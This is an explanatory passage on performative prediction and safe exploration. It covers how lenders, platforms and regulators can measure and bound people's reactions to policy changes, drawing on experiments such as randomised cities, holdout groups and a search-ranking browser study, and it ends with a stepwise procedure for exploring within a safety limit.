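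Making oversight predictable has drawbacks. If two physicians check each of the first 100 patients, the company pays for 200 reviews before the AI issues anything on its own. A company that knows when review will loosen also has a reason to be most careful just before that point, like the broker who behaved well during the lender's trial. And a list of triggers covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of. Utah therefore keeps the right to end a pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets either the office or the company withdraw at any time and for any reason, so the pilot can end suddenly even though its stages make ordinary changes predictable.

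Advance notice helps most when people need time to adjust. Suppose the town announces that in six weeks its limit will fall from 10 near misses to 6, and the company immediately cuts its fleet from 80 robots to 20. Pedestrians gradually become more careful again, and the rate falls from 7.6 to 5.9 by the deadline. Five weeks' notice would have been too short, because the rate would still have been 6.1. After eleven weeks, the company can increase its fleet to 40 robots. With no notice, it would have had to stop the service.

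The notice period protects the company but exposes pedestrians to almost six weeks of more near misses than the town now considers acceptable. When the danger is serious, a regulator may not be allowed to wait. California's rules, for example, require the DMV to suspend a testing permit immediately if public safety on the road requires it. A company can prepare for such a suspension by holding a separate permit for a more cautious way of operating, as Cruise did with its safety drivers.

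## How can the reaction be measured, and how fast should exploration go?

To set a safety margin, a lender needs a bound on how strongly people will react to a policy change. But it can measure the reaction only by changing its policy, and without the bound it doesn't know whether the change is safe.

Most research simulates the reaction instead of measuring it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* found no work that had recorded a distribution map from real deployments, and it gives three reasons. The record would cover only policies already tried. It would apply to only one model design, because the map takes that model's parameters as input. Gathering it could also be expensive or even unethical. A lender doesn't need the whole map, only an upper limit on the reaction near the policies it plans to use next.

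### Small changes around a safe policy

In the earlier lending example, a is the share of applicants approved and x is how far applicants tailor their forms. Defaults per hundred loans are 2 + 5a + 6x and must not exceed 7. Each round, x closes 2% of its gap to 0.5a, so if a stays fixed, defaults eventually settle at 2 + 8a. The lender doesn't know these formulas and wants to estimate the 8, which is the long-run effect of a on defaults.

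The lender could compare shares just above and below one it trusts, such as 0.5. Defaults settle at 5.84 per hundred loans for a = 0.48 and 6.16 for a = 0.52. To measure this difference of 0.32 with a standard error of 0.1, the lender needs about 113,000 loans at each share. Its estimate of the slope is then 8, with a standard error of 2.5. If it halves the distance between the two shares to be more careful, it needs four times as many loans to estimate the slope with the same precision.

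The result applies only near 0.5. If tailoring becomes worthwhile for brokers at a share of 0.55, nothing in the comparison will reveal it.

*Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) instead defines sensitivity by how much prediction errors differ between the data from two deployments. This is convenient for an institution that already records its errors. However, a change in behaviour could leave the errors the same and still increase the harm that the safety limit covers.

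### Why an ordinary A/B test can miss the reaction

Companies usually test a change by applying it to a small random group and comparing that group with everyone else. Suppose the lender has settled at a share of 0.5 and applies a share of 0.6 to a random 1% of applicants. Brokers respond to the lender's overall share, which has hardly moved, so x stays at about 0.25 in both groups. The test group has 6.5 defaults per hundred and the others have 6, so the change appears to add 0.5. Once the lender applies it to everyone, x rises to 0.3 and defaults settle at 6.8. The test missed the extra 0.3 because both groups faced the same brokers. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

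*Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2019) illustrates the problem with a college subsidy. A small trial makes college cheaper for a few people and leaves graduate wages unchanged. If everyone received the subsidy, more graduates would compete for jobs, their wage advantage would shrink, and college would become less attractive. Wager and Xu cite a setting in which ignoring this effect makes the estimate wrong by a factor of about ten. According to *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021), the same problem arises in any trial that shifts supply or demand when prices affect the outcome, so the average difference between treated and untreated people no longer measures what the policy would do.

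The error can go in either direction. The trial overstates the benefit of the subsidy, and the lender's test understates the harm of approving more people.

### Randomising groups, days or expectations

The lender could instead choose whole cities at random and raise the share for everyone in them. If each city has its own brokers, those brokers will react as they would to a full launch, and the comparison will eventually show the whole increase of 0.8. If brokers sell their advice online, part of the reaction will spread to the comparison cities.

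Randomising groups also leaves much less data. Wager and Xu give the example of a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries. If it randomises by country, its effective sample size is at most 100.

Another option is to change the policy for everybody on randomly chosen days. But for a ride-hailing company, the difference between a rainy day and a sunny one may be larger than the effect of a change in drivers' pay, and having more drivers doesn't average out the weather. Daily switching also misses slow reactions. If the lender alternated between shares of 0.45 and 0.55, x would stay near 0.25 and the difference in defaults would be 0.5 instead of 0.8, the same error as in the A/B test.

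A long-run holdout group is better suited to measuring slow changes. The institution keeps a small random group on the old policy for months or years after the launch. If programmers gradually stop checking a new coding assistant's edits, for example, the difference in faults between them and the holdout group will grow. A two-week test would end too early to show this growth.

But a reaction that affects the whole market also affects the holdout group. Suppose the lender moves to a share of 0.6 and keeps 1% of applicants on 0.5. Once brokers have adapted, the main group has 6.8 defaults per hundred and the holdout group has 6.3. The difference is again only 0.5, which leaves out the 0.3 by which the holdout group's own rate has risen from its level of 6 before the launch. The lender can attribute that rise to brokers only if nothing else changed in the meantime, so it would also want to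 compare with a city where it had not raised the share.

An institution can measure how people react to its learning rule by varying what they expect while keeping its current policy fixed, as the South African lender and the music-player researchers did. Such experiments don't require a riskier policy today, though a lender has to keep any promise it makes.

### Recovering a market-wide effect from small changes

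Wager and Xu found a way to estimate the full effect while keeping the low risk of an A/B test. They consider a platform that pays freelance workers, such as drivers, for each job. Every day the platform randomly raises or lowers each driver's pay by a small amount, so the average hardly changes and the market stays as it was. A regression with these pay changes as the predictor and each driver's choice to work as the outcome shows how strongly one driver responds when only that driver's pay changes.

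This is not yet the effect of a raise for everybody, which would attract more drivers and leave fewer jobs for each. The platform therefore needs a model of how the number of jobs per driver depends on how many people are working. In the simplest case, a fixed number of jobs is shared equally. Suppose the experiment shows that a 1% rise in expected earnings makes drivers 1% more likely to work. If everyone gets a 1% raise and the number of active drivers grows by g percent, each driver's earnings rise by only about 1 − g percent. Drivers respond to that smaller rise, so

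g = 1 − g,

which gives g = 0.5. A raise for everyone has half the effect that the individual responses suggest.

In Wager and Xu's simulation, the payment started at 30 and the best payment was about 17. Their method got close to 17 while varying individual payments by only 0.5 in either direction. Offering everybody a random payment between 10 and 30 each day also led to a reasonable choice, but the platform had to use many poor payments to find it.

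Small random changes suit a system with a safety limit, but they are not enough by themselves. The method works because drivers affect one another only through their total supply, and the platform knows how that supply affects the number of jobs each driver gets. The lender cannot count tailored forms and doesn't know how much damage each one does. The model also assumes that drivers correctly anticipate their earnings each day, so it leaves out reactions that build up over months. Without a measurement that tracks x, the lender could use small random changes to estimate the 5 in its formula but not the remaining 3.

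*Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets* (2025) has a similar aim for markets with fixed central rules. It estimates the effect of a small reform, such as subsidising slightly more participants, without comparing different markets. Like Wager and Xu's method, it applies to small changes to the policy in use.

### Learning from past changes

An institution that has changed its policy before may already have useful data, but the data can be misleading because the institution usually had a reason for each change. If the lender raised its approval share whenever the economy was strong, its records may show fewer defaults at higher shares even though a higher share causes more defaults.

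Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, study how a platform's past actions affected what people consumed. Standard methods need records of the platform taking different actions under similar conditions, which a consistent algorithm may never have done. Cheng and colleagues instead model how consumption changes over time, and prove that the platform's influence can be estimated if outside events sometimes shift consumption and the algorithm responds to those shifts in a suitable way. This avoids a new experiment, but the institution has to justify its model.

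### Performative power and the search experiment

Performative power measures how much a platform can change people's behaviour through its choice of algorithm. Let a₀ be the platform's present action, A a set of alternatives, and z the behaviour of interest. Then

performative power = the largest value, over all a in A, of the average of E|z(a₀) − z(a)|,

where the average runs over people or events and E denotes an expected value. Sensitivity caps the reaction per unit of policy change, whereas performative power gives the total effect of the most influential action on a particular list.

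In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured the reaction for online search without help from the search companies. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged each search's results before the user saw them. It could swap two of the top three results, hide advertisements and shopping boxes, or leave the page alone. This took about 40 milliseconds, and a user who repeated a search got the same arrangement. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms.

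Over five months, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning. The researchers discarded each participant's first four days, when people might have behaved differently because they had just joined a study. Nearly all the clicks were on Google:

| Change to the page | Effect on clicks |
|---|---|
| First result moved down one place | Its click rate fell from 43% to 24% |
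| First result moved down two places | Its click rate fell by 27 percentage points |
| Second result moved down one place | It lost 39% of its clicks |
| First result moved down, with advertisements and shopping boxes above it | It lost 66% of its clicks, on searches where Google shows a shopping box |

Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. A search engine that judged its ranking by clicks alone would find support for each of these arrangements, much as a lender's data support a performatively stable policy. Still, Google's original first result received more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension moved them there.

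The experiment measures only immediate reactions. Its analysis assumes that a rearranged search does not affect how the person behaves in later searches. The researchers therefore kept the changes small, and users in an early test gave no sign of noticing them. Over several years, a worse ranking might drive users away, and website owners might redesign their pages to suit it, but neither reaction would appear in these data. The researchers also contacted the participants personally rather than drawing a random sample. The size of the effect may still be typical, since the European Commission had reported a similar loss for a two-place drop in Britain.

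The experiment's main limitation for setting a safety margin is that it gives only a lower bound on how many clicks Google can redirect, because some untested arrangement might redirect more. A lower bound suits a competition authority that wants to prove that a company has power. A safe exploration method needs an upper bound, which tested actions can't provide without an assumption about the untested ones.

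### Waiting or reserving room in advance

Even a lender that knows how strongly people react must decide how quickly to move. If it raises its share by 0.1, defaults rise by 0.5 per hundred at once and by another 0.3 as applicants adapt. After t rounds, 0.3 × 0.98ᵗ of that reaction is still to come. The number of rounds until less than 0.05 remains is

ln(0.3 / 0.05) / ln(1 / 0.98) = 88.7,

so the lender must wait 89 rounds. That is three months if a round is a day and more than seven years if it is a month. Greater precision is fairly cheap, since halving the remainder to 0.025 takes only 34 more rounds. If applicants adapted half as fast, however, the wait would double to 179 rounds.

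Waiting after a step does not make the step safe, because defaults can pass the limit during the wait, as they did after the lender's earlier move to a share of 0.9.

The lender can instead reserve room for the full reaction at the start, by treating the 0.3 as if it had already happened. From a settled share of 0.4, where defaults are 5.2, it can then go straight to 0.6, because

5.2 + 1.0 + 0.6 = 6.8.

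It needs to know how strongly applicants adapt, but not how fast. It must still keep a running total of the reactions yet to come.

Waiting helps when the lender's bound is too cautious, because once applicants have settled, the lender can release the part of the reserve that proved unnecessary. But if it wrongly believes that applicants settle in 20 rounds, it will release that part with two-thirds of the reaction still to come. The lender should therefore set aside a reserve before each step and release it only after a wait based on the slowest plausible reaction.

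### How often to update

Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, studied the choice between retraining every round and waiting. In their model, the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states depend on the current policy and on what they were in the previous round. Their waiting time is

k = ln(d / (δι)) / ln(1 / ε),

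where d is the most the environment can change in one round, δ is the desired accuracy, ι measures the influence of the current policy and ε measures how much carries over from the previous round. This has the same form as the lender's calculation, in which 98% of the gap carries over.

Rank and colleagues proved that waiting reduces the number of retrainings needed to approach a stable policy, though it can increase the total number of rounds. When the policy has little influence on the environment, waiting also allows a much weaker regularising penalty.

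They also developed a method that uses the data gathered while waiting, combining samples from all the waiting rounds but taking more from the recent ones. With three rounds and a growth factor of 2, one-seventh of the samples come from the first round, two-sevenths from the second and four-sevenths from the last. They tested the method in a grid world where one program proposed an actor's moves and another overrode some of them, adjusting gradually to the first program's policy. The method retrained only once every three rounds but still settled sooner than retraining every round, whether the second program adjusted quickly or slowly.

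Mixing old and new data needs more care when there is a safety limit. If the lender averages its readings over all 89 rounds after a step of 0.1, it misses 0.14 of the 0.3 extra defaults. If it averages only the last ten rounds, it misses about 0.05 and still has ten times as much data as the final round alone would give.

In a September 2026 paper, Farina and Perdomo study how few deployments are enough to find a stable mixture of policies. They point out that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method deploys a model from the region still under consideration, uses the responses to work out which direction lowers the loss, and discards the part of the region in the opposite direction. It repeats this until little of the region is left, then calculates how often to use each of the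 deployed models, without further deployments.

For a model with d parameters and a permitted error of ε, the number of deployments grows roughly as d · log(1/ε). With one parameter and an error of 0.01, this is about 7 deployments, ignoring constants. A standard no-regret method whose average regret shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds would need about 10,000. Farina and Perdomo also proved that when the permitted error is small, no method can use substantially fewer deployments than theirs in the worst case.

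These savings do not directly apply to safe exploration. The method sets no safety limit on the models it tries. A lender that searched shares from 0 to 1 by repeatedly halving the range might try 0.5 and then 0.75, where defaults would settle at 8. The theorem also assumes that people react fully to each model and keep no memory of earlier ones. If applicants took 89 rounds to adapt to each share, seven deployments would take more than 600 rounds.

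Still, fewer, larger changes can save time when people adapt slowly. Suppose the lender wants to go from 0.375 to 0.625 and waits after each step until less than 0.05 of the reaction remains. One step of 0.25 takes 135 rounds, while five steps of 0.05 take 331, because the waiting time grows only with the logarithm of the step. The large step is safe only if the lender can reserve the whole 0.75 in advance and is sure that the same sensitivity applies all the way to 0.625. With small steps, the lender can find out that it was wrong about the sensitivity before it reaches 0.625.

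*Dissecting Performative Prediction* offers no solution for cases where the reaction takes years and nobody has a trustworthy simulation. Learning from real deployments may take too long to be practical in those cases.

### A procedure for exploring

An institution could put these methods together in the following order.

1. Identify who can react. For the lender, this includes applicants, brokers, rival lenders and regulators. The types of feedback loop that Fybish and Susnjak describe can serve as a checklist. A policy can change who applies, what their forms say, whether they repay and which outcomes the lender gets to record. The lender should also ask who would gain by influencing its next update. This step rests on judgement, because no theorem can show that the list is complete.

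2. Bound or measure the reaction. The experiment should expose everyone who reacts together, so a lender worried about local brokers would randomise cities. It should then use the top of the confidence interval instead of the best estimate. With an estimated slope of 8 and a standard error of 2.5, the one-sided 95% bound is about 12.1. Statistical theory supports that calculation if the cities are separate and people have settled. Applying the bound to shares that nobody has tried is a matter of judgement.

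3. Choose the step and the waiting time. At a settled share of 0.5, the lender has room for 1 more default per hundred. With a slope of at most 12.1, it can raise the share by 0.08. The theorem for Performative Risk Control supports this kind of margin, provided that the sensitivity bound is correct and people have settled before each step. Rank and colleagues' theorem gives a waiting time for reaching a stable policy, but the institution must supply the speed of the reaction. If it cannot estimate the speed, it should keep the whole reserve in place.

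4. Protect a fallback. In the lending example, every share up to 0.4 is safe after any history. A real lender wouldn't know that, but it could keep a small random group on its fallback share. If brokers affect all applicants equally, the default rate in this group shows what would happen immediately if everyone returned to that share. With the main group settled at 0.58, the rate at 0.4 would be 5.7. The proof that a fallback works assumes that it stays safe, and the holdout group tests this assumption. Judgement is still necessary about whether a full retreat would itself provoke a new reaction.

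5. Set stopping rules before exploration starts. The lender should stop raising its share if defaults plus the outstanding reserve would exceed the limit, or if defaults rise by more than it reserved. It should return to the fallback while the fallback group's rate is still safely below 7, because waiting longer could leave it with nowhere to go. Sequential statistical tests can limit false alarms when the lender checks its data every week. Where to put the thresholds depends on how bad a violation would be and how long a retreat would take. Since people may behave well only until a review is over, the lender should keep checking after the last planned step.
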